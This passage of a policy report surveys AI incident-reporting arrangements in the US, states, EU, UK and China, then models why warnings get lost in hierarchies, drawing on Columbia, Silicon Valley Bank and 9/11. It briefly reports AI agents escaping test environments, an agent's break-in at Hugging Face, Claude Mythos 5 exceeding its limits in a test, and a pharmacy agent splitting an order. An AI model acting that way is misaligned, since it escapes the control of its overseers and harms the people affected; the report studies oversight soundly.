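Michael's job matters most for surfacing failures. He is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February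 2027.

Companies are already supposed to be reporting. The Force's leaders told them that week that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. But the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so for now the warning rests on political pressure. That pressure can be effective with companies that depend on the government's goodwill, as Anthropic's quick response to the visa case suggests. It may have less effect on smaller developers that the White House doesn't know about.

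The Force fits Provan and Kenis's idea of a coordinating body fairly well, since it exists only to coordinate. However, its leaders all have demanding jobs elsewhere, and it has no money for its own staff. Unlike a normal coordinating body, it also sits at the top of a hierarchy. If two departments disagree about who should handle a report, the Force can take the dispute to the president or his chief of staff within hours. Getting a report to the right department is harder. No AI statute would require Michael to pass a developer's warning to any other agency, or prevent him from doing so.

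Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, also heads the FTC, which has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments. The Force wants to hear from some of the companies the FTC is investigating, but a company that reports to the Force may reasonably wonder whether the FTC will also read the report.

CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, has no visible role in the Force. It was missing from the project the day after Trump announced it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later it was still absent from public discussion of the Force, and outside experts thought the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA could be involved in private. It already runs a channel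 for incident reports from those operators, and if the Force builds a second one, somebody will have to connect the two.

CISA helped write the October guidance on control incidents with NIST and the NSA, and for this purpose the three agencies are a jointly governed network. One of the guidance's voluntary practices is "Notify Government", but the NSA's announcement gives companies no address to report to and no deadline. A developer following the advice could reasonably call the NSA, CISA, NIST, the FBI or Michael's office.

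The guidance is more concrete about links between companies. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up channels for outsiders to report a control incident or share information about one. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July if it had known which developer to contact.

### Federal rules still on the way

The federal rule closest to taking effect concerns cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its statutory deadline for writing the detailed rule, then missed its September target. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November,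 according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

Unlike most AI rules, CIRCIA sets a deadline for the agency that receives a report. Once the rule takes effect, CISA must make reports available to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, and any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must send it to CISA within 24 hours. This makes CISA a lead agency with binding links to the rest of the government.

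CIRCIA places the duty to report on the victim, which limits its use for AI failures. If an agent breaks into a power company, the power company reports the incident, but it may not know that an AI developer was responsible. The developer has to report under CIRCIA only if it is also a covered operator that has suffered an incident. In a case like Hugging Face's, US authorities would therefore receive the victim's report under CIRCIA, while EU authorities would receive the developer's under the AI Act.

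CISA recently expanded its voluntary reporting form to collect more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The extra detail should help when an AI agent has hacked something, but it seems a poor fit for failures by a model that files visa applications.

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a separate AI incident programme for the military as part of the annual defence bill. The defence secretary would name one official to manage how the department reports, tracks, analyses and fixes AI incidents, according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026). Troops, civilian staff and contractors at any level could report incidents through a protected process, and the programme would share the lessons learned.

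The draft set up a hierarchy that was attractive in some ways. It covered events in which an AI system could foreseeably have caused unintended harm, including near misses, and systems that operated outside their approved limits even if nothing broke. It also let people at the bottom report without going through their superiors. But it was vague about who would be required to report and who would only be allowed to, and Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises contractors, expected that companies might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the department. At the time, no federal programme monitored AI incidents comprehensively.

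Three broader bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them as the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that regulator would be the obvious recipient for incident reports. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could shorten the detection delay more than any deadline would, because the evaluators might see a problem before the company does.

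In the meantime, the White House is relying on promises from companies. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline was added to a one-page accord from September, which still has no penalties. Auditors may well catch failures that staff have missed, but they would work for the company, and the accord doesn't name a public authority they must tell.

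### State laws

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced AI models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must also run a channel for the public to report incidents, which matters when a developer hasn't noticed a failure or doesn't want to disclose it.

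Emergency managers are reasonable recipients of reports if the worry is a catastrophe, because they already know how to mobilise fire services and hospitals. They know much less about AI models and can't order a developer to change one. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties in court.

SB 53 allows the office to pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but doesn't require it to. Officials must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the reports, though from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the details removed. Another developer with the same weakness in its test environment might therefore learn about it up to a year later, and perhaps not in enough detail to recognise it.

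New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. It puts oversight in a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long collected incident reports from banks. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It resembles the other two laws and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

One failure could therefore require several reports. A developer that discovered a qualifying incident on 1 March 2027 would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. For those 12 days, New York officials might know about a danger that California officials didn't, unless New York chose to share the information. California's law allows its emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule or guidance document in place of a separate state report. This could eventually reduce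 the duplication, but there is currently no suitable federal rule.

The state laws cover a narrow set of failures and companies. Axios notes that they did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no deaths or injuries.

### Britain and China

The British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation left AI to existing regulators and made central government responsible for monitoring risks across them. Britain still has no general duty to report AI incidents. A hospital that finds a fault in an AI medical device would deal with the medicines regulator, and a company that leaks personal data has 72 hours to tell the information commissioner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require a first report on serious cyber incidents within 24 hours, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre. The bill covers networks and essential services,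 so it would apply to an AI failure only if the failure disrupted one of them.

The AI Security Institute knows more about advanced models than any of these regulators, but it has no power to demand a report, and developers work with it by agreement. This year it saw Claude Mythos 5 exceed its limits during a test it was running itself. The British regulators are best described as separate hierarchies. They cooperate on many subjects, but no law makes them a network for AI failures.

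China's system is the clearest hierarchy of all. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents that took effect on 1 November 2025, with a deadline for each step up:

- An ordinary network operator has four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace office.
- If the incident is major, the provincial office has one hour to report to the national administration, and must tell other relevant departments at its own level.
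- An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report to the department that oversees its sector and to the police.
- That department then has 30 minutes to pass a major incident to the national administration and the Ministry of Public Security.

A major incident at an ordinary company should therefore reach the national level within five hours, and one in critical infrastructure within an hour and a half. The provincial office's duty to notify other departments links branches of the hierarchy, and few Western AI rules contain such a link.

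These rules cover incidents that harm networks, data or the services running on them, and their listed causes include software faults as well as attacks. They would cover an AI agent that crashed a payment system, but probably not one that exceeded its instructions without causing damage. Separate 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content to the authorities when they find it, which is a different problem from an AI system escaping control.

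Most deadlines, including the short ones, start only once somebody has recognised an incident. A four-hour deadline probably leads companies to send reports before they know the cause. That may be the right trade-off for a fast-moving failure, but it leaves officials with a lot of guesswork.

### Links between governments

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses automated classification to collect incidents from news articles. Nobody has a duty to report to it, so it can find a failure only after the news has covered it. This makes it useful for studying patterns but nearly useless for early warning. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which would let governments that adopted it describe incidents in the same terms.

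The United States and China have a more direct link, at least formally. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel connects senior officials who have the authority to act. However, they can share only incidents that have been reported up to them, and US law defines no path for a developer's report to reach that level. The two governments would also have to agree to tell a rival about their own companies' failures.

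### Who has to pass a report on

The table describes each system as of December 2026, including several not yet in force. The last column uses hierarchy and Provan and Kenis's three forms of network, with shared governance labelled "jointly governed".

| System | First recipient | Deadline | Must the recipient tell others? | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models (Article 55) | AI Office; national authorities "as appropriate" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No duty in the article | Lead agency |
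| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73, in practice from December 2027) | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | Yes: the Commission at once, and rights bodies in some cases | Lead agency (the Commission) |
| Spain, under the draft law | AESIA or a sector supervisor | As Article 73 | As Article 73 | Lead agency |
| Ireland | One of fifteen authorities | As Article 73 | As Article 73 | Coordinating body |
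| US Super Intelligence Force | Michael's planned reporting system | None in law | No | Coordinating body under the president |
| US voluntary practices | "Government" | None binding | No | Jointly governed network |
| US CIRCIA rule (pending, cyber incidents only) | CISA | 72 hours; 24 for ransoms | Yes: relevant federal agencies within 24 hours | Lead agency |
| US defence programme (proposed) | A designated official | Unclear | Would circulate lessons | Hierarchy |
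| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No, but it may | Hierarchy |
| New York (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Unclear | Hierarchy |
| UK | Whichever regulator covers the sector | Varies | No duty specific to AI | Separate hierarchies |
| China (cyber incidents only) | Provincial office, or sector department and police | 1 to 4 hours | Yes: the national level within 30 to 60 minutes if major | Hierarchy |
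| OECD monitor | Nobody; it collects news | None | Publishes what it finds | No reporting structure |
| US–China channel | The other government | Unclear | Unclear | Link between two hierarchies |

Only three rows contain a clear duty to pass reports on. Two of those cover cyber incidents rather than AI failures, and the third, Article 73, will apply to almost nothing before December 2027. These duties appear in both hierarchies and networks with a lead agency, so the choice of structure doesn't seem to determine whether a legislature includes one. Governments that built their systems on existing law for dangerous products or cyberattacks carried the duty over from that law. The EU and California rules written specifically for advanced AI models don't include it.

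An explicit duty might matter less than it appears from the table. Officials talk to each other, and the AI Office would presumably call a national authority about a dangerous model even if no rule required it. But informal calls depend on officials realising who needs to know. An emergency manager in California may not know which federal office looks after AI developers' test environments, or that any office does.

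Most other countries seem to be no further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, compared 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. A Cambridge researcher co-led the work. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better at setting up institutions. The study lists incident sharing and cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps.

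The comparison probably rates some countries too high and others too low. It relies on published documents, so it would miss a confidential hotline and might credit a law that nobody has used. Because it combines reporting and near-miss sharing in one indicator, it can't show how many countries collect reports but keep them in one office. It also predates the Super Intelligence Force.

Another gap is that nearly all the binding AI rules require reports only from developers of the most advanced models or makers of high-risk systems. The pharmacy chain whose agent split a $60,000 order is neither, and reordering stock is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The chain could have kept quiet without breaking any of the AI reporting laws described here. When it wrote to the state pharmacy board, it was guessing which authority to tell, and the board had no rule for where to forward the letter.

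## Why do warnings get lost on the way up a chain of command?

A warning sent up a chain of command has to get past several people, and any one of them can stop it. Some will mistakenly reject a real warning. Others will hold it back because passing it up means extra work or a risk of looking foolish. This can happen inside a single company or agency, before anyone considers which other authority to tell. Official inquiries found versions of this problem behind the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

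### Reviewers in a row

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) offers a simple model of honest mistakes. It compares two ways of organising people who decide whether to accept projects and sometimes judge wrongly. In a hierarchy, every reviewer in turn must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", the reviewers decide separately and one approval is enough, much as an inventor turned away by one company can try another. The paper is about whole economies, but the model also applies to warnings if "approve" means "pass on".

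Suppose that each reviewer forwards a certain kind of report with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* reviewers, a hierarchy forwards the report with probability *p*ⁿ, because every reviewer must approve it. A polyarchy loses the report only if everyone rejects it, so the report gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With two reviewers, the polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive unless *p* is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore lets through more reports of every kind, including false alarms.

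Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports of AI failures, of which 10 are real. Each of three reviewers forwards a real warning with probability 0.8 and a false alarm with probability 0.1. The table shows what reaches the top official on average. The last column gives the total number of reports the reviewers read, assuming they skip any report whose outcome is already decided.

| Rule for passing a report on | Real warnings passed on (of 10) | False alarms passed on (of 990) | Reports read |
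|---|---|---|---|
| Only one reviewer | 8.0 | 99 | 1,000 |
| All three must agree (hierarchy) | 5.1 | 1 | 1,123 |
| Any two must agree | 9.0 | 28 | 2,181 |
| Any one is enough (polyarchy) | 9.9 | 268 | 2,695 |

The hierarchy loses about half of the real warnings, even though each reviewer recognises four out of five. But the official gets only about six reports, five of them real. Under the polyarchy, the official gets 278 reports and has to pick out the ten real ones.

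Adding levels to the hierarchy soon stops helping. A fourth reviewer would stop slightly more real warnings than false alarms (1.0 against 0.9), because the first three have already removed nearly all the false alarms.

The best rule depends on how harmful a missed warning is compared with a false alarm. With these numbers, and ignoring the effort of reading, the hierarchy is best if missing a real warning is less than about seven times as bad as chasing a false one. The polyarchy is best if it is more than about 250 times as bad. In between, requiring any two reviewers to agree is better than either. Sah and Stiglitz later studied committees of this kind in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), including how much agreement a committee should require.

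If each false alarm wastes one day of an investigator's time, 250 of them waste roughly a working year. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face almost certainly does more damage than that, but a fake tip to a police website probably doesn't, so the same agency might reasonably want different rules for different kinds of failure.

### Shared blind spots and second-guessing

Real reviewers are rarely independent. The second may read the first one's summary instead of the original report, or all three may have the same training and the same idea of what a dangerous failure looks like. If the three always agree, every rule in the table passes on 8 real warnings and 99 false alarms, and the extra reviewers add nothing. Shared judgement therefore means that a hierarchy loses fewer real warnings, but it also removes much of a polyarchy's advantage.

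Warnings about unfamiliar failures are even harder to pass up the chain, because *p* may be low for every reviewer. If each reviewer would recognise a new kind of failure only one time in five, three reviewers in a row pass on fewer than 1 in 100 such warnings, while a polyarchy of the same three passes on nearly half.

The probabilities may also change with the structure. Sah and Stiglitz expected reviewers in a hierarchy to be more lenient, because they know somebody will check their decisions. Reviewers in a polyarchy should be stricter, since nobody rechecks what they approve and another reviewer has already turned down some of the projects they see. This would narrow the gap in the table, and it can reverse the ranking. With fixed error rates, a hierarchy does relatively better as good projects become rarer. But in an example where reviewers choose their own standards and a bad project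 loses as much as a good one earns, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half the projects were good.

In the same example, when good projects are rare, the best two-level hierarchy has one strict reviewer who blocks every bad project and one lenient reviewer who lets every good one through. This suggests that an agency should filter warnings at one level and tell the other levels to pass on nearly everything.

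An agency can also keep its hierarchy and change its decision rule. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if a hierarchy lets a project go ahead unless every reviewer vetoes it, it accepts the same projects as a polyarchy. But lower levels then have to tell higher ones what they rejected, which takes time. Written rules on what staff must report upwards can have a similar effect in less time.

### Delay and workload

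Warnings also get held up because reading takes time, so mistakes are only part of the problem. Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. It judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to act on information it receives.

In this kind of model a hierarchy can be fast. Suppose 64 field offices each send in a figure, and each person can read one item per hour. A manager working alone needs 64 hours to add up the figures. If eight assistants add up eight figures each and a chief then adds their eight subtotals, the job takes 16 hours. Eight people can do it in 11 hours if they each read eight figures and then combine their subtotals in pairs over three one-hour rounds. The person who ends up with the total has then read raw figures as well as reports from colleagues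 who had combined different numbers of figures.

Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, notes that the efficient organisations in Radner's model are generally uneven hierarchies with "skip-level" reporting, where a manager takes reports from people of different ranks. In these hierarchies, everyone, including the person at the top, handles the same amount of raw data.

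In Van Zandt's model of an organisation that has to keep up with changing conditions, a central office that shares out resources among *n* shops needs 4 + log₂ *n* steps to reach a decision, or 10 steps for 64 shops. If the organisation adds eight divisions with eight shops each, a division can decide how to share resources among its own shops in 7 steps, but the centre takes 14. An extra tier may therefore speed up the response to a warning about a failure that one office can fix, but slow down the response when only the top can fix the failure. According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, delegating doesn't always cut delay, because a manager can't read current data while reading a subordinate's report.

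In one of the cases Patacconi models, the best hierarchy becomes flatter as urgency rises, with each manager supervising more people.

These models mostly concern information that people can summarise without much loss, such as totals or the highest number in a list. The important fact in a warning may be an odd detail that a good summary could leave out.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a different reason for having levels. Front-line workers learn to solve common problems and pass only the hard ones to specialists, as at a help desk. If front-line staff can handle 95% of 1,000 problems, the specialists see 50. This is an efficient use of expertise, because specialists are expensive and would otherwise spend time on routine questions.

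It depends, however, on front-line workers knowing when a problem is too hard for them. That is a fair assumption when a problem stumps them, but a rare and unfamiliar failure may look like an easy problem they have solved many times. The pharmacy chain's bookkeeper attributed fifteen strange invoices to a billing error, a sensible guess in a job where billing errors are common. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents in a test and advised that the test need not stop. In both cases, competent people examined the evidence and closed the matter at the lowest level, so no specialist had the chance to disagree.

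### Why people hold back

If Sah and Stiglitz are right about leniency, middle managers should pass more up when they have more superiors to catch their mistakes. Organisational psychologists predict the opposite, because people fear criticism from above or feel they have no control over what happens to their suggestions. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested the two predictions, first in a company and then in a laboratory.

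The company was a European consumer goods firm with about 50,000 employees. From 2006 to 2008 it invited all of them to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager judged whether each idea was relevant to the local business, the whole company, both or neither. Superiors reviewed the ideas relevant to the whole company, and local colleagues handled the local ones. Nobody reviewed the rejected ideas again.

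Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas and 110 managers, controlling for each idea's topic and wording and for characteristics of the manager and submitter. Managers in more hierarchical divisions passed fewer ideas up. One additional manager at a division's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas coming up from below. The same managers showed no such pattern when judging whether an idea was worth pursuing locally, which suggests they weren't just harsher in general.

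The field result is weaker than the number of ideas makes it look, because the study measured hierarchy for whole divisions and the firm had only three. Any other difference between the divisions could have produced the same pattern, so the 10% figure is best treated as a hint about the size of the effect.

The experiment is cleaner. Sixty students played employees with either one or two superiors. In each round they saw ten ideas, five of them good, and had enough money to check six precisely before deciding which to pass up. Everyone shared in the organisation's profits, so they all had a reason to get good ideas through. The students then split into three groups:

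- One group carried on as before. With a second superior they passed up slightly more ideas, as Sah and Stiglitz would expect, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.
- Another group paid a fine for each bad idea they sent up, which stood in for fear of criticism. A second superior made almost no difference to them either.
- The last group paid a fee for every idea they sent up, good or bad. This stood in for the time people spend answering questions from above. With a second superior, they sent up about two fewer ideas out of ten.

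Hassle therefore reduced forwarding far more than fear did. The second superior probably made the effect of hassle worse because the first faced the same fee and would also forward less, so the student's effort was more likely to be wasted.

But the comparison depends on prices that the experimenters chose. Students could avoid most of the fines by checking ideas first, but they couldn't avoid the fee. In real organisations, a false alarm may also damage someone's reputation or lose them a promotion, which a small laboratory fine hardly captures.

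Neither test involved bad news. Research on "organisational silence", the term for employees withholding concerns, suggests that warnings may fare worse than ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky's review cites studies from the 1970s in which people were especially reluctant to tell superiors anything negative. It also cites a 2003 survey of 40 employees by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, in which hierarchy was a reason given for keeping quiet in about a fifth of the cases. Reitzig and Maciejovsky consider the direct evidence scarce, and surveys this small can't show whether hierarchy caused the silence or only accompanied it.

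If the experiment carries over to AI failures, reducing the work that comes with filing a report could help as much as promising not to punish the person who files it. An engineer who expects questions from three levels of management has a good reason to wait and see whether the problem goes away.

### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

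Engineers reviewing film of Columbia's launch spotted the foam strike the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they asked a manager that day for pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three such requests during the flight, and at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. NASA never obtained the pictures.

By the afternoon of 17 January, before any analysis had started, managers had told staff that the foam strike was not a safety issue and could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway, and their estimates of the foam's size and speed proved remarkably accurate. The software they used to predict damage showed the foam going deeper than the heat-shield tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this, partly because the software had overestimated damage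 in tests, even though the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris in those tests.

The mission's managers never got a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty in this analysis. "Probably safe, but we have never tested anything this big" reached them as something close to "safe." Sah and Stiglitz's model builds in the same limitation, since a lower reviewer can send up only a verdict of good or bad.

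Some questions got no reply, including one that Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed to a manager on the Sunday. He had asked whether anyone was arranging for the crew to inspect the wing.

Columbia's mission management team was supposed to meet every day but met five times during the flight. On 21 January it discussed excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before it turned to the foam. Linda Ham, who chaired the team, said there wasn't much anyone could do about damage during the flight. She was more interested in NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if those reasons didn't hold up. The schedule had no spare days left by December, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme was mostly concerned about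 the foam's threat to the schedule.

Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that Ham, who was running the shuttle mission, did not know about the three requests for pictures. NASA officially withdrew one of them, and a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Apparently nobody told Ham that engineers in several places wanted pictures.

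The warning failed at more than one level of the chain. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and after a strike in October 2002, managers for the first time classified this kind of foam loss as less serious than an "in-flight anomaly". That shared experience lowered everyone's concern at once, which is when extra reviewers help least. Safety staff, whose job was to provide a separate check, mostly stayed silent, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

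Pictures might not have saved the crew. CBS News reported that Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that even the best spy satellites might not have shown the damage, and Furniss reported that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. But asking for them would have taken little effort, and by March 2003 the US mapping and imagery agency had agreed to photograph shuttles in orbit routinely, so engineers on later flights would not have to persuade a manager to ask.

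### Silicon Valley Bank

At NASA, the person in charge didn't know what the engineers wanted. By contrast, the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, knew about many of the bank's problems and still acted slowly. The bank, which had once held more than $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. beSpacific, summarising a later review by the Fed's inspector general, puts the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

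The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They were preparing to downgrade its rating for that risk when it collapsed.

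The review attributes part of the delay to a policy change that put more weight on reducing the burden on banks and on building a strong case before acting. Staff became slower to act and more reluctant to escalate.

If reviewers at every level become slightly stricter about which warnings they pass on, far fewer warnings can reach the top. In the example of the three reviewers, suppose each passes on real warnings with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The share of real warnings that reaches the top falls from 51% to 34%, though each reviewer could defend their new standard as reasonable.

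There is reason to be cautious about the policy explanation. The Fed was judging itself, and Michael Barr, who led the review, was signalling tougher rules for medium-sized banks at the time, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* noted. He therefore had some reason to blame the lighter approach he had inherited. The blog bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about supervisory culture the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. The open warnings and their dates are much firmer evidence. They show that detection and even formal reporting can work reasonably well while the last step, getting someone to use their authority, takes years.

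### The case for filtering

This evidence makes hierarchies look worse than they are, because disasters prompt inquiries into rejected warnings, while nobody investigates the thousands of false alarms that a good filter stopped. People at the top have limited time, and NASA's mission managers spent some of theirs on a jammed camera, which suggests that they needed better filtering at least as much as they needed more reports.

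Too many reports also cause delay. Suppose that the agency with 1,000 reports has five investigators, and that each report takes one investigator two working days. Under the polyarchy, 278 reports would keep them busy for about 111 working days. If they opened the reports in random order, a real warning would wait about 11 weeks on average. Under the hierarchy, they would finish all six reports in four working days. The hierarchy is much faster for the five real warnings that get through, but the other five never reach the investigators.

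An agency can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping every report that at least one reviewer flagged and investigating those that most reviewers flagged first. Investigators would then reach nine of the ten real warnings within about 15 working days, and the tenth would still be in the queue. However, all three reviewers would have to read all 1,000 reports.

Hierarchy also suits some tasks better than others. In Columbia Business School's description of his research, Adam Galinsky argues that hierarchy helps when one person's choices affect everyone else's, and hurts when useful information could come from anywhere. By that reasoning, it helps with ordering a company to shut down a model but hurts with noticing that something is wrong with the model.

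AI may reduce the work of reading reports. Anthropic has had Claude examine the 9.2 million transcripts that its search for break-ins flagged. An agency could similarly have several AI reviewers read every report. But three copies of the same model would tend to miss the same things, so they may be little better than one reviewer at catching an unfamiliar failure.

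## Why do agencies holding parts of the picture fail to combine them?

Agencies fail to combine what they know mostly because nobody has the job of doing it. Secrecy, legal rules and poor databases make the job harder. The US government removed many of those obstacles after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but in December 2009 its analysts missed a plot to blow up an airliner even though they could read most of the evidence.

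NASA engineers had a warning that stalled on its way up. When two agencies each hold only part of the information, there may be no warning to send up until someone combines the parts, as staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026 by comparing credentials.

### Why fragments look harmless

Suppose a million people hold visas for a country and ten of them are planning an attack. Two agencies each keep a list of suspicious visa holders. Each list includes eight of the ten plotters and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. Only about 1 in 1,250 people on either list is a plotter, and no agency could investigate 10,000 people to find eight.

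If the agencies judged independently, about 106 names appear on both lists, and about six of those are plotters. Being on both lists raises the chance that someone is a plotter to about 1 in 17, which is high enough to justify an investigation.

But neither agency knows which of its 10,000 names are among the 106, so it can't find them by asking the other about its most worrying cases. Somebody has to compare the whole lists, and even that misses three or four plotters who are on only one list or on neither.

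### What the CIA and FBI knew in 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA, which gathers intelligence abroad, had known about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, for 20 months. The FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the United States, did not start searching for them until two weeks before the attacks, although both men had used their real names.

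The details come mainly from *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. In January 2000, CIA officers followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, then lost him in Bangkok. He and Hazmi flew on to Los Angeles. Over the next 19 months, several people had a chance to pass on what they knew.

| Date | Fragment | Who had it | What stopped it |
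|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Mihdhar has a US visa | CIA | Nobody took charge of the case once the trail went cold |
| March 2000 | Hazmi has flown to Los Angeles | CIA | Several officers opened the cable, but the one who had handled the case had moved on |
| January 2001 | A man behind the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* was at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | CIA | The information was in internal CIA reports that the FBI's investigators couldn't see |
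| July 2001 | Many people of interest to investigators are attending flight schools in Arizona | FBI, Phoenix | The headquarters managers named on the agent's memo didn't see it until after the attacks |
| August 2001 | Mihdhar is probably in the United States | FBI headquarters | An analyst believed the law kept criminal investigators out of the search |

On 11 June 2001, people who between them knew most of the available information about Mihdhar met in New York. An FBI analyst showed surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and why the people in them were being followed. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but believed he wasn't authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed the CIA analyst would speak up if he knew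 anything.

She also did not tell the agents that she had read NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility they knew from an earlier case. The reports carried a notice that criminal investigators could see them only with the Justice Department's permission. Mihdhar received a new US visa two days later and flew into New York on 4 July.

Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, made the link that the two agencies had missed for 19 months. A CIA colleague had asked her to reread the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. She began on 24 July and found the visa record that day. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and understood at once what it meant. Three days later both men were on the watchlist.

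The search went slowly. FBI headquarters sent its request to New York on 28 August and marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

### News that travelled sideways

In mid-August, FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but was paying to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but a warrant under foreign-intelligence law required evidence connecting him to a foreign power, and headquarters thought the agents lacked it.

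The British government could have helped supply that evidence. The FBI's London office asked for information on 21 August, but British officials treated the request as one of many. When the office asked again on the day of the attacks, they learned within two days that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. A convicted al-Qaeda bomber who was already cooperating with US investigators also recognised him from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought either piece of information would have broken the deadlock over the warrant.

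George Tenet, the director of the CIA, heard about Moussaoui on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The FBI's acting director didn't hear about him until 11 September. In this case news moved faster between agencies than up the FBI's chain of command, but this didn't help, because Tenet saw it as an FBI case and didn't discuss it with the FBI or the White House.

### How well the usual explanations fit

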